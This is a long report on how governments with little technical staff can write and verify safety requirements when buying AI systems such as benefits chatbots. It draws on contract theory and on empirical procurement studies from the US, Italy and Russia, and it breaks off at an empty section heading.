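# Whether less experienced governments can specify and verify safety properties when buying AI

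## How governments buy AI and what a safety requirement is

Public procurement is how government offices buy goods and services from outside suppliers, usually under rules that open the contract to competition. Governments also get most of their AI from outside suppliers, including writing assistants, software that sorts documents, face matching at airports, and chatbots that answer residents' questions. The company that sells the system is the vendor, whether or not it built the underlying model. The office buying the system often has few technical staff and has bought little or no AI before.

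An office that wants a safe system must specify safety properties and verify that the system has them, and it can manage one of these jobs and fail at the other. A safety property is a limit on harmful or wrong behaviour, such as a maximum error rate, resistance to misuse, or notice before the model changes. The office writes these limits into the specification, which is the part of the tender or contract that sets out what the system must do and how well. Verification means finding out whether the system keeps to the limits, using evidence that the vendor does not control.

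### How much governments spend

Analysts usually count AI contracts by searching for keywords, so the totals depend heavily on the method. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, found 1,743 new US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, 98.9 per cent of it at the Defense Department. An older and much-repeated figure comes from a market-research service for contractors: GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put federal AI commitments at $5.6 billion over those three years. For January 2022 to September 2023, Denford and colleagues had found only $675 million. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, which probably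 reflects what each team counted as AI. On either count AI is a small part of federal buying, which came to about $793 billion in fiscal 2025 according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the audit arm of Congress.)

*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counted 554 AI contracts from January to October 2026, worth between £1.5 billion and £1.6 billion, compared with 520 worth £1.18 billion in all of 2025. Contracts since 2018 total £5.2 billion, though £1 billion of that is a single supercomputer contract from the national weather service.

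Keyword counts miss much of the AI that a small office uses. The Open Contracting Partnership, a group that works on procurement reform, interviewed more than fifty practitioners for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025). They described offices buying far more ready-made licences than custom systems, often through software platforms they already had. AI also arrived without an AI purchase, through free pilots, grants, university partnerships and new features in existing tools.

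### Who is a less experienced buyer

A less experienced government is a public buyer of any size or income level with few technical staff and few earlier AI purchases. It lacks buyer competence, meaning the skill, staffing and cooperation an office needs to plan, award and manage a contract well. National wealth is a poor guide to buyer competence. Auditors interviewed officials at five large US federal agencies for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and officials at all five reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between bids.

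Poorer countries differ widely. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, contrast India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates with Fiji and the Caribbean states, and argue that real inclusion in AI governance means being able to evaluate models and regulate procurement. So a small US city, a school district and a national ministry in a poorer country can face much the same problem when they receive a vendor's proposal, though the city can more easily afford to hire a consultant.

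### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a county wants a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they may claim. The purchase starts with a statement of need, which says which benefits and residents the chatbot should cover and what it should do when it cannot answer. The county can include a safety property in this statement, in plain words, before anyone has mentioned a product, because caseworkers already know which wrong answers cost people money.

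Market research comes next. Staff compare products, question vendors and watch demonstrations. The county can do a rough check at this point if it brings its own questions. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) advises federal agencies to ask for demonstrations and tests under conditions close to real use. Vendor capture, in which a vendor's interests shape what the buyer asks for, checks or renews, can also begin this early.

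The county then writes the specification, which is the main point where a safety property enters the purchase. It can draft the wording itself or borrow a model clause, ready-made contract language that many buyers can reuse. It can also turn to an intermediary, an outside body that drafts, tests, certifies or advises on a buyer's behalf. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* says that procurement staff have most control over how the office scores bids and what terms the contract contains, but can only influence the requirements. Those depend on programme and technology staff. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI* reports that technology and procurement teams typically work apart, and that both join the planning later than they should.

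In the solicitation, the county publishes its specification and invites bids. Adding requirements after that is awkward because vendors have based their prices on the published specification. The legal route used for the purchase can also limit what a government can require. A team at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that it had used an existing contract to save time, and that the contract's terms didn't let it require further testing from the vendor after the award.

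The county's first good chance to verify anything is during bid evaluation, when it can run each product on held-out test data, which the vendor has not seen and so cannot tune the system to. OMB requires federal agencies to test proposed systems at this stage "to the greatest extent practicable", but no such rule applies to counties.

The contract signed at award largely settles the county's rights for the next few years. If the county wants to test the live system later, the contract has to include the right to do so and the access that testing needs. OMB requires federal agencies' contracts to let them evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and says the vendor should not have access to the data used for independent evaluations.

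Acceptance follows delivery. An acceptance test, agreed in the contract, is one the system must pass before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The county has a strong bargaining position at this stage because the vendor is still waiting to be paid.

Post-award monitoring means checking how the system behaves in use after the contract is signed. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to restore the old version if the new one falls short. Monitoring is often assigned to the IT department or the department that uses the system, so the person doing it may never have read the system's specification.

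The cycle ends when the county renews the contract or leaves the vendor. The county can use its monitoring results to make this choice, and can add a safety property that it missed the first time. Its choice can be limited by lock-in, which is dependence on one vendor because leaving would cost too much.

Some purchases never pass through these stages. GAO describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance, to which the vendor had added a chatbot that nobody required. OMB's rules also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. In these cases nobody has written a specification to verify the AI against.

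### Why AI is harder to pin down than most purchases

A county that buys office chairs can inspect a few and assume the rest are alike, but a chatbot may answer one resident correctly and the next one wrongly, and rewording a question can change the answer. Its quality is therefore measured by how often it answers well across many questions, and a handful of good answers in a demonstration is weak evidence of that. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) calls this probabilistic behaviour a fundamental barrier to using language models in high-stakes public casework. It adds that an auditor cannot trace whether an answer came from the right legal provision.

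*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots at three US federal agencies have already handled more than 70 million interactions. It also cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could fire workers for reporting harassment. The paper's benchmark tested ten AI models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions drawn from government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. The best model scored 78 per cent, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93 per cent. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The scoring was also strict, because a model had to pick exactly the right set from eight options, so a question marked wrong does not always mean a harmful answer. For a county, the more important result is that average accuracy fell from 66 per cent on federal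 questions to 57 per cent on local ones.

The product also changes after the county has paid for it. Developers keep updating their models, and an update can improve most answers but make others worse. Benefit rules change too, so a chatbot that isn't updated will gradually become inaccurate. Contract theorists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify in advance what will happen in every circumstance. All long contracts are somewhat incomplete, but a contract for a system whose underlying model may change is more incomplete than most.

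A few large firms produce most of the leading language models, so a company selling benefits chatbots to counties has probably built its product on another firm's model. The vendor can promise a low error rate, but it may not know how the developer tested the model or when the model will change.

### Four ways to write one requirement

The county wants its chatbot to give correct answers. It could put that into the contract in any of these forms:

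1. The chatbot shall be safe and accurate.
2. The vendor shall make reasonable efforts to keep the chatbot's answers accurate.
3. No more than 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers shall be materially wrong.
4. No more than 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers shall be materially wrong, on test questions that the county holds and the vendor has not seen. An evaluator whom the county names shall grade the answers against the published benefit rules, before acceptance and every three months afterwards. The county pays nothing until the chatbot passes, and may end the contract if it later fails twice.

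The requirement must also define a "materially wrong" answer, for example as one that would lead a resident to miss a benefit they are due or to claim one they are not due. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration.

A requirement that a chatbot be "safe and accurate" is hard to verify, even though it sounds strict. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists "safe" among the unverifiable terms to avoid, together with "adequate", "robust" and "user-friendly". If residents complain, the county must first persuade a court or arbitrator to accept its reading of the words. It might win if the chatbot's advice was as bad as MyCity's. If the chatbot is wrong one time in fifteen, the county has little evidence of a breach, since the vendor can reply that every such system makes mistakes and that the county knew this when it signed.

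If the vendor promises only reasonable efforts, any dispute will be about the vendor's conduct rather than the chatbot's performance. Many legal systems distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to try. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, make this distinction in an article reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. Under that article, a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* notes that parties sometimes use such clauses to weaken the main obligation when the outcome is uncertain. To win, the county would have to show that the vendor did less testing or repair than a comparable company would have done, and the vendor holds most of that evidence. A high error rate would not be enough, because the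 vendor could cite results like those of Liu and colleagues to show that its competitors do no better.

The vague wording may even create only this weaker duty. Under the next article of the Principles, also on Unilex, the kind of duty depends partly on how the contract expresses the obligation and on the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result. Because AI is known to be fallible, a vendor could argue that "accurate" meant only an honest attempt at accuracy. A county's contract falls under local law, which may differ from the Principles, but a vendor could make this argument in many places.

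Under a maximum error rate, the vendor must deliver a result and cannot defend a failure by showing that it worked hard. But the county still cannot easily prove the error rate, because the clause does not specify which questions count. The vendor can test on well-known federal programmes and report a pass while the county tests on local housing grants and reports a failure, and both reports may be accurate. One model in the study by Liu and colleagues scored 22.5 percentage points lower on municipal questions than on federal ones. If the clause gives only a number, that number can also be badly chosen without anyone noticing. On the study's benchmark questions, all ten models and the average human participant would have exceeded a 2 per cent limit.

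Only the fourth wording gives the county evidence to use in a dispute, because it provides a dated result from a test both sides agreed to and attaches a consequence to that result. The vendor can still object that the evaluator graded badly or departed from the procedure, but a third party can decide those narrow questions. The test does not have to be complicated. For one part of *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), researchers took 50 US government benefits and used the eligibility rules on a government website to write two cases for each, one in which the person qualified and one in which they did not. With cases paired this way, a chatbot that always says yes gets exactly half of the answers right. A county could build its answer key in the same way from its own rules, but it would need enough cases that a chatbot is unlikely to pass by luck.

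### Specifying and verifying as separate abilities

The four wordings also show that specifying a safety property can be easier than verifying it. A county clerk can copy the fourth wording from another county in an afternoon. But the clause has no effect without people to write the test questions, keep them from the vendor, grade the answers and repeat the test every quarter. The difference is even clearer when a contract requires notice before a model change. One sentence specifies the requirement, but a buyer that never re-runs the same questions may not notice when a vendor changes the model without saying so.

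A government can also have capable technical staff but lack clear contract requirements. Officials working on Maven, a US military system that picks out possible targets in satellite and aerial images, told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly. Their staff could judge what the vendors delivered, but the officials could not hold the vendors to account without clear requirements in the contracts. They have since been adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts.

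The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) says buyers need enough technical understanding to define what a system should do and to check whether the supplier delivers it over time. Its survey covers 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, but not Germany or the United States, and reflects practice in 2023 and 2024. In 21 of these countries, the central government gave offices some support in procuring AI. Fourteen required a risk assessment before a system went into use, and 11 audited systems afterwards.

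## What contract theory predicts for a buyer who cannot check quality

Contract theory studies agreements between people who know different things or cannot foresee everything that will happen. Economists worked out most of its results long before governments bought AI, using examples such as used cars, prisons and building sites. The results apply to a county buying a benefits chatbot only to the extent that their assumptions hold, and some of those assumptions fit AI badly.

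### Quality the buyer cannot see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, models a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the going price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75, so nobody buys. A lower price doesn't help, because at a price p the average quality falls to p/2 and the buyer's valuation to three quarters of p. No cars are sold, although buyers who knew each car's quality would have bought them.

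A county's purchase rarely collapses like this, since the office has a budget and a deadline. The county is more likely to buy a worse product. A vendor that spends $200,000 testing its chatbot against local benefit rules has to recover the money in its price, and a county that cannot tell a tested chatbot from an untested one has no reason to pay more for the tested one. Careful vendors then stop testing or stop bidding. Akerlof counts the loss of honest sellers as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

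The lemons argument depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. Akerlof notes that trade still happens if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. A vendor that has built its chatbot on another firm's model may know little more than the county does about how often the chatbot errs. If so, there is no lemons problem in the strict sense, but the chatbot is no safer. The vendor could find out by testing, but it has little reason to pay for tests that won't let it charge more.

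*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the economics of credence goods, where an expert seller knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. A mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, so the customer may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, whereas someone who buys a bad car finds out after a few months of driving. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts such goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it.

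Buyers can judge some qualities of a chatbot by using it, as with wine, but not others, as with a repair. Staff will notice outages and slow replies within days. They will probably not notice that the chatbot wrongly turns away one applicant in fifteen for a housing grant, because residents who hear that they don't qualify usually go away. So an office can use a system for years and still be an inexperienced buyer when it comes to safety. But the error rate is hidden only because finding it takes work, and a county can find it in a week by running its own test questions.

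### Work the contract does not reward

A county might respond by paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that can backfire when the buyer can measure only some of what it wants. They note that commercial building contracts often include incentives for finishing on time, but homeowners' contracts rarely do, even though delays to home remodelling are frequent and very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor the quality of the work as well. If a homeowner rewards speed but cannot monitor quality, the builder works fast and takes little care.

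In the model, a contractor divides attention between t₁, which nobody can measure, and t₂, which raises a measured result x. The buyer pays a fixed sum β plus α for each unit of x. The contractor's effort cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the job is worthless to the buyer if t₁ is zero. If α is above zero, the contractor puts everything into t₂, because only attention to t₂ earns money. The best payment rule of this kind is therefore a flat fee, with α set at zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

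Suppose the county pays its chatbot vendor a bonus for each enquiry that never reaches a caseworker. The vendor can earn it by making the chatbot answer everything, including questions it should refer to a caseworker. Similarly, if the bonus were for accuracy on federal programmes, the vendor would shift engineers away from work on local ones.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions matter here. The first is that the tasks compete for attention. When work on one task makes the other easier, they find that rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive. Some safety work is like this. A vendor that builds a good system for keeping federal rules up to date can probably reuse it for county rules. The second assumption is that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it. That is plausible for a teacher, another of their examples, but less so for a company whose managers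 answer to investors.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. By analogy, the county could buy the chatbot from one firm and pay a different firm a flat fee to test it.

Even a flat fee rewards a vendor for spending less. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model this incentive under an incomplete contract, one too vague to forbid cost cuts that lower quality or to require improvements. Their contractor can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improvements worth β(i). Each unit of effort costs one dollar, so society would want cost-cutting to stop when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the last dollar of effort saves one dollar more than the damage it does. The contractor continues until c′(e) = 1, because the government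 bears the damage. The contractor also improves quality too little, because it must negotiate with the government for payment and gets only half the gain.

A government employee needs approval to cut costs or improve quality, which restrains harmful cuts but weakens the motive to improve anything. Hart and colleagues conclude that government should do the work itself when cost-cutting does great harm and either innovation matters little or government employees are nearly as good at it as contractors. They favour contractors for rubbish collection, where poor work does little damage, and for weapons, where the buyer can specify performance well. Few counties could build a chatbot themselves, so the useful comparison for them is with weapons. Buying is safer when the specification covers more of the damage b(e).

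The government in Hart and colleagues' model has one advantage over a less experienced buyer, because it can observe quality even though it cannot prove it to a court. A buyer that can't observe quality at all will not pay extra for an improvement, so the contractor's share of the gain falls from half to nothing. The model therefore understates the problem for a county with no one to examine the system. Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though they admit that untrained prison guards might be an exception. Advice on benefits might be another, because skipping a few days of testing can cost many residents money.

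"The Proper Scope of Government" uses private prisons as its main case. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards that a contract could adopt, 38 of them mandatory for accreditation. The standards were precise about meals but vague about the use of force, and they mostly required a prison to have written policies without specifying what the policies should contain. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

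The clearest failure was an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey. ESMOR won the contract by bidding far below a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract permitted, and gave them less training than the contract required. The centre had a riot in June 1995, and Hart and colleagues conclude from the immigration service's report that the service had not done all it could to enforce the contract. Better drafting might have prevented the hiring, but not the lack of training, which already breached the contract. Hart and colleagues say that no systematic evidence on prison quality existed, so the case illustrates their model but does not test it.

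### How much to write down in advance

If gaps in the contract cause the harm, the county might try to write a longer one. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models this decision, and *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) restates the model in a simple form. The buyer chooses how complete to make the design, meaning the probability that it covers whatever happens later. More complete designs cost more, especially for complex projects. The buyer also chooses between a fixed price and a cost-plus contract, which reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee.

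A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to keep costs down. But if something happens that the design doesn't cover, the two sides have to renegotiate, and haggling destroys part of the project's value. A cost-plus contract adapts more easily. For a given design, then, a fixed price is better when:

extra cost under cost-plus > probability of a gap × value lost to haggling

Suppose cost-plus would add $50,000 to the bill, and haggling over a gap would lose $250,000 of value. The fixed price is better if the chance of a gap is below 20 per cent. Complex projects have more gaps, so cost-plus suits them better in this model.

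Private builders in Northern California seem to have followed this logic. Between 1995 and 2000 they negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential projects, usually a sign of cost-plus terms, and put 18 per cent out to open bidding. Public bodies in the same data used competitive bidding for 97 per cent of their projects. The costs of adapting a contract can be large even for routine work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates them at 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid for highway paving.

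Both the underlying AI model and the benefit rules will change during the contract, which seems to favor a flexible agreement. But a cost-plus contract requires somebody to judge whether the vendor's hours were necessary, and to a county without engineers those hours are another credence good. The contracting model also assumes that the parties will notice gaps in the specification. When a building plan is wrong, the parts don't fit and work stops, but a chatbot with a gap in its specification keeps answering questions, so the two sides may never notice the gap and renegotiate.

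The county can partly avoid the choice by specifying the result and leaving the method to the vendor. A maximum error rate on the county's own questions still makes sense after the vendor replaces the model, but a list of technical features may not. The county must update the questions when the benefit rules change, so the contract should allow updates. Model clauses reduce the work of designing the contract. Industry sources told Bajari and colleagues that standard construction contracts are more common among less experienced buyers, while large buyers may write their own.

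Kettl (1994), in *Sharing Power*, reached a related conclusion from case studies, including a federal telephone system, toxic waste clean-up and nuclear weapons production. Kettl found that government rarely buys in truly competitive markets and has often judged its purchases poorly, so it has to become a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, puts Kettl's test as three questions: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what the government received.

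Kelman, writing on federal procurement about a decade after Kettl first made the argument, points out that a buyer need not know how to produce what it buys, but does need to specify requirements, choose a supplier and manage the contract. If a county is buying a benefits chatbot, caseworkers who know the rules can do much of the specifying and grading, though they may need help designing a fair test. Specifying and testing resistance to deliberate misuse takes more technical skill. Kettl's claim also leaves open whether something other than the buyer's skill, most obviously a harsh contract, could keep a vendor honest.

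### What a penalty can do when checks are weak

Suppose the vendor can save an amount c by skipping safety work. The county catches it with probability q, and having caught it, collects a penalty F with probability e. A vendor that cares only about money will do the work if

q × e × F ≥ c

Suppose the saving is $200,000, the penalty is $500,000 and e is 0.9. If the county would catch the vendor 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is $360,000, so complying is cheaper for the vendor. If it would catch the vendor only 20 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is $90,000, and the vendor gains $110,000 by skipping the work. The vendor breaks even at a detection rate of about 44 per cent.

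To get the same deterrence at 20 per cent, the county would need a penalty of more than $1.1 million, which may exceed the value of the whole contract. Large vendors will probably refuse such a penalty, and a small one may accept because it would go bankrupt before paying. Harsh terms can therefore replace checking only to a limited extent, especially in small contracts.

Harsh terms work even less well when the test is inaccurate. Suppose the county's test also fails 10 per cent of vendors that did all the safety work. Doing the work now lowers a vendor's chance of failing only from 20 per cent to 10, so the penalty has to be about $2.2 million to deter vendors from skipping it. An honest vendor then expects to lose about $200,000 to false alarms, as much as the safety work costs. It will either add that amount to its bid or not bid, which brings back the problem Akerlof described and the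 contract was meant to solve.

Repeating a weak check is often more practical than raising the penalty. If each quarterly check has a 20 per cent chance of catching the vendor and the checks are independent, four checks have a 59 per cent chance of doing so at least once. With the original $500,000 penalty and no false alarms, the expected penalty is about $266,000 and compliance pays again. The county must change its questions each time, because a test that contains nothing about housing grants will miss the same flaw every quarter. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms, which is a reason to retest before imposing a penalty.

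Verification raises q, and a clear specification mostly raises e. The county's willingness to act also affects e, and a lack of it was part of the failure at Elizabeth. If e is zero, neither good tests nor a large penalty will deter anyone.

### What can discipline a vendor without an expert buyer

The most direct evidence on substitutes for expertise comes from a laboratory market for credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) varied liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability requires the seller to supply a service that solves the buyer's problem, and verifiability lets the buyer see which service the seller supplied. In theory either should be enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability was crucial and verifiability had only a minor effect. Reputation made little difference. Competition lowered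 prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient without liability.

Seeing which service the seller supplied tells a buyer much less than testing whether it works, so these results don't show that testing is useless. An experimenter can also impose liability as a rule of the game, but a county has to prove a breach and collect damages.

Liability works well for AI failures that are visible and have an identifiable victim, such as a leak of residents' data or a chatbot outage on the day applications close. It also works for wrong advice like MyCity's if a reporter or lawyer can reproduce it. In these cases the people harmed do part of the county's checking. Liability is weak when the victim never finds out, as with the applicant whom the chatbot wrongly turns away, or when the vendor has too little money to pay. A vendor may also blame the developer of the underlying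 model, so the contract has to make the vendor liable for the whole product.

Repeat business works like an addition to the penalty. If a vendor would also lose future profits worth L when caught, it complies when q × (eF + L) is at least c. With a 20 per cent detection rate and the $500,000 penalty, L would have to be at least $550,000. One small county seldom offers that much future profit. Lock-in reduces L further, because a vendor that expects renewal even if it is caught has little future profit at risk. Repeat business is most useful when contracts are short and the county can replace the product, as with a ready-made chatbot licence that the vendor has not tied to the county's case files.

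Reputation can make L much larger, because the vendor may also lose sales to other customers. Akerlof describes brand names as a way for customers to retaliate, since they stop buying when disappointed, and observes that American restaurant chains cluster on highways, where travellers don't know the local choices. A county buying from a well-known AI company is in a similar position, except that a traveller can tell when a meal is bad, while the county may not be able to tell when an AI system is unsafe.

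Reputation works for AI only if somebody detects a fault and tells other buyers. Suppose twenty counties use the same chatbot and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. If their checks are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one finds it. That helps the other nineteen only if the county that finds the flaw publishes the result and they all run the same version. Future buyers must also be allowed to count the flaw against the vendor. Bajari and colleagues found that negotiated building contracts tended to go to larger and more experienced firms, which fits the idea that private buyers rely on reputation. A public office that must accept the lowest qualifying bid cannot easily do the same.

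A county can also benefit from more demanding customers even when there is no public scandal. If a vendor has to pass a federal agency's tests, it will probably sell much the same model to counties. This helps with properties that matter to all customers, such as resistance to attempts to extract private data, but not with the county's own benefit rules. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested were weaker on local questions.

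Competition pushes vendors to do better on whatever buyers can compare. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers have exactly the right incentives when competition is perfect and customers can judge quality and pay for it themselves. Residents can't choose between rival county chatbots, so the county has to compare them. It can compare prices, response times and the number of languages without help. If price is the only reliable comparison, the bidder that plans the least safety work has an advantage, as ESMOR did. Vendors can compete on safety if the county tests every bidder's product on the same held-out questions, but competition then only supplements the county's own check of quality.

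### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theory would be of little use if it fitted every outcome. Applied to less experienced governments buying AI, it implies at least the following:

1. More competent offices get better results from similar contracts, with the largest difference where quality is hard to observe. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, find an effect of this kind in ordinary US federal contracts. If competence made no difference to AI purchases, reputation or liability would probably be doing more than the models suggest.
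2. Offices with few staff take more of their specifications from vendors, because writing a design is expensive and the vendor already has one. Evidence that such offices usually write their own requirements would count against this.
3. Strong clauses change vendors' behaviour only where somebody checks or harm is easy to see. The prediction fails if offices that copy good wording and never test get systems as safe as those that do test.
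4. Vendors perform better on what the contract measures than on related things it leaves out. An equally good record on both would suggest that the tasks help each other, or that vendors care about more than payment.
5. In offices that don't test, residents, journalists and auditors discover most of the serious failures. Frequent discoveries by the offices' own staff in ordinary use would mean that AI is less of a credence good than it appears.
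6. Outside bodies help more when they test systems or share test results than when they only supply contract language. The opposite finding would mean that buyers' main difficulty is specification.

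## Statistical studies of how buyer competence affects results

Economists have used data on millions of ordinary government purchases to test the first of these predictions, that more competent offices get better results. None of their studies is about AI, but they show how much the buying office matters when the law and the product stay the same, and they give some idea of what helps a weak office.

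Offices buy different things, so a simple comparison of their results would mislead. A hospital that pays more for chairs may be buying better chairs, and a space agency whose projects run late may have taken on harder projects. The value of each study therefore depends on how well it accounts for these differences.

### Italian offices buying the same goods

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, compared the prices that Italian public bodies paid for standard goods. Their data came from a national statistics office survey of 6,068 purchases of 21 goods, such as paper, desks and laptops, by 208 public bodies. The survey recorded models, delivery terms and maintenance terms, so the economists could compare very similar items. Some bodies consistently paid more than others. According to a summary by Decarolis and colleagues, the bodies would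 have saved 21 per cent of their spending if all of them had paid as little as the buyer at the tenth percentile, who paid less than about nine buyers in ten. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) later reused the data in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*.

When a public body overpays, Bandiera and colleagues call the waste "active" if the official gains from it, as with a bribe, and "passive" if the official does not, as with red tape. To separate the two, they studied the introduction of Consip, a national purchasing agency that Italy set up in 2000. Consip negotiates framework agreements, under which a chosen supplier must deliver to any public body at set prices. In a working-paper version of the study, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti reason that an official who profits from high prices has a reason to avoid Consip, while one who buys badly does not. So if the offices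 that overpay most are also the most likely to use Consip, most of the waste is probably passive. On this reasoning, passive waste made up 83 per cent of the total and active waste 17 per cent.

The 83 per cent does not measure lack of skill, because a capable purchasing officer may overpay when the office's rules leave no choice. Bandiera and colleagues also found that prices varied with how a body was governed. The inference is indirect too, since a corrupt office might buy some goods through Consip to avoid suspicion. But the result suggests that an honest office can lose a lot of money by buying badly, even when buying something as simple as paper.

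### What the central agreements changed

Bandiera and colleagues estimated that buying through Consip lowered prices by 28 per cent compared with what other offices paid when they bought on their own. Lotti and colleagues show that Consip's arrival also lowered the prices those other offices paid.

Consip entered the markets for different goods at different times. Lotti and colleagues compared the prices of 3,794 purchases of 13 goods that offices made outside Consip, before and after it entered each market, adjusting for general price changes and differences between offices. These prices fell by 22 per cent on average after Consip's entry and stayed lower for at least eleven quarters. Correcting for this fall in the benchmark prices raised the estimated saving from buying through Consip to 37 per cent. Adjusting for brands as well lowered the estimate to 20 per cent.

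Offices buying on their own could have gained by threatening to use the Consip agreement if a supplier's price was too high, or by learning from Consip's published prices what a reasonable price was. The threat would work only while an agreement was in force, but prices did not rise when agreements expired, so information seems the better explanation. It also fits the finding that most of the savings came from complex goods such as laptops and projectors, since any office can find out what paper should cost.

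Laptop prices were falling anyway, which could exaggerate the effect. When Lotti and colleagues allowed each good to have its own price trend, the estimated saving dropped to 18 per cent and became much less certain. However, prices were not falling before Consip entered, so a trend is less likely to explain the whole effect.

The most relevant result for less experienced governments is that savings appeared only in the half of offices that had paid the most before Consip arrived. Some of those offices may have had a run of bad purchases and would have improved without help. But Lotti and colleagues also sorted offices by how much they had bought before, which is close to a direct measure of experience, and again found savings among those that had bought least. This suggests that a published benchmark helps novices more than experts.

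Central agreements suit some purchases better than others. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, reports that Italian municipalities make about 20 per cent of their purchases through such agreements, mostly of interchangeable goods and services. It gives school catering as an example of a service for which the buyer must define what it needs. A benefits chatbot is more like school catering than like an interchangeable good such as paper, because the county has to decide which rules and residents the chatbot should cover.

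### Russian officials who change employers

The largest study, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2017, revised 2022), separates the skill of the individual official from that of the organisation. It covers 16 million purchases of goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016, all made through electronic auctions under the same federal rules. Best and colleagues used the text of each contract to sort the goods into narrow categories, and left out services and construction because those vary too much to compare by price.

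Russian purchasing officials often change jobs or work for several organisations at once. If official B replaces official A at a school, and the school then pays less for the same kinds of goods, B is probably the better buyer. The data contain about 65,000 such replacements. When an organisation moved from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, the prices it paid fell by about 18 per cent. They fell at the time of the switch, not before it, and switches in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount. This makes it hard to argue that good officials merely joined organisations that were already improving.

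Officials and organisations contributed roughly equally and together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices when measured by standard deviation, or about 15 per cent by variance, the more usual measure. The practical effect is still large. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of officials and organisations to the level of the 75th percentile would save 12 per cent of spending, or about $10 billion a year. For medicines, which they could match almost exactly, they estimated 20 per cent of the variation by their preferred method and 30 to 40 per cent by the others. They consider the preferred method less reliable for medicines because the sample is smaller.

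Low prices can come with late delivery or faulty goods, so Best and colleagues built a quality index from delays, overruns, renegotiations, complaints, cancelled contracts and substandard products. Officials who paid less also tended to do better on this index (a correlation of 0.42), as did organisations (0.48). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model might lead one to expect the opposite, since these officials had a clear duty to get low prices and quality was harder to judge. But the index covers only problems that somebody noticed, so the correlations are weak evidence about defects that nobody looks for.

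The better officials attracted more bidders, set lower maximum prices and avoided a rush of purchases at the end of the financial year. They were also more experienced and more specialised in particular products. In one poorly handled purchase, of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the official disqualified a firm for not stating the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids remained, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. Regional measures of corruption predicted very little, which is consistent with the Italian result.

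### A fixed rule in weak and strong hands

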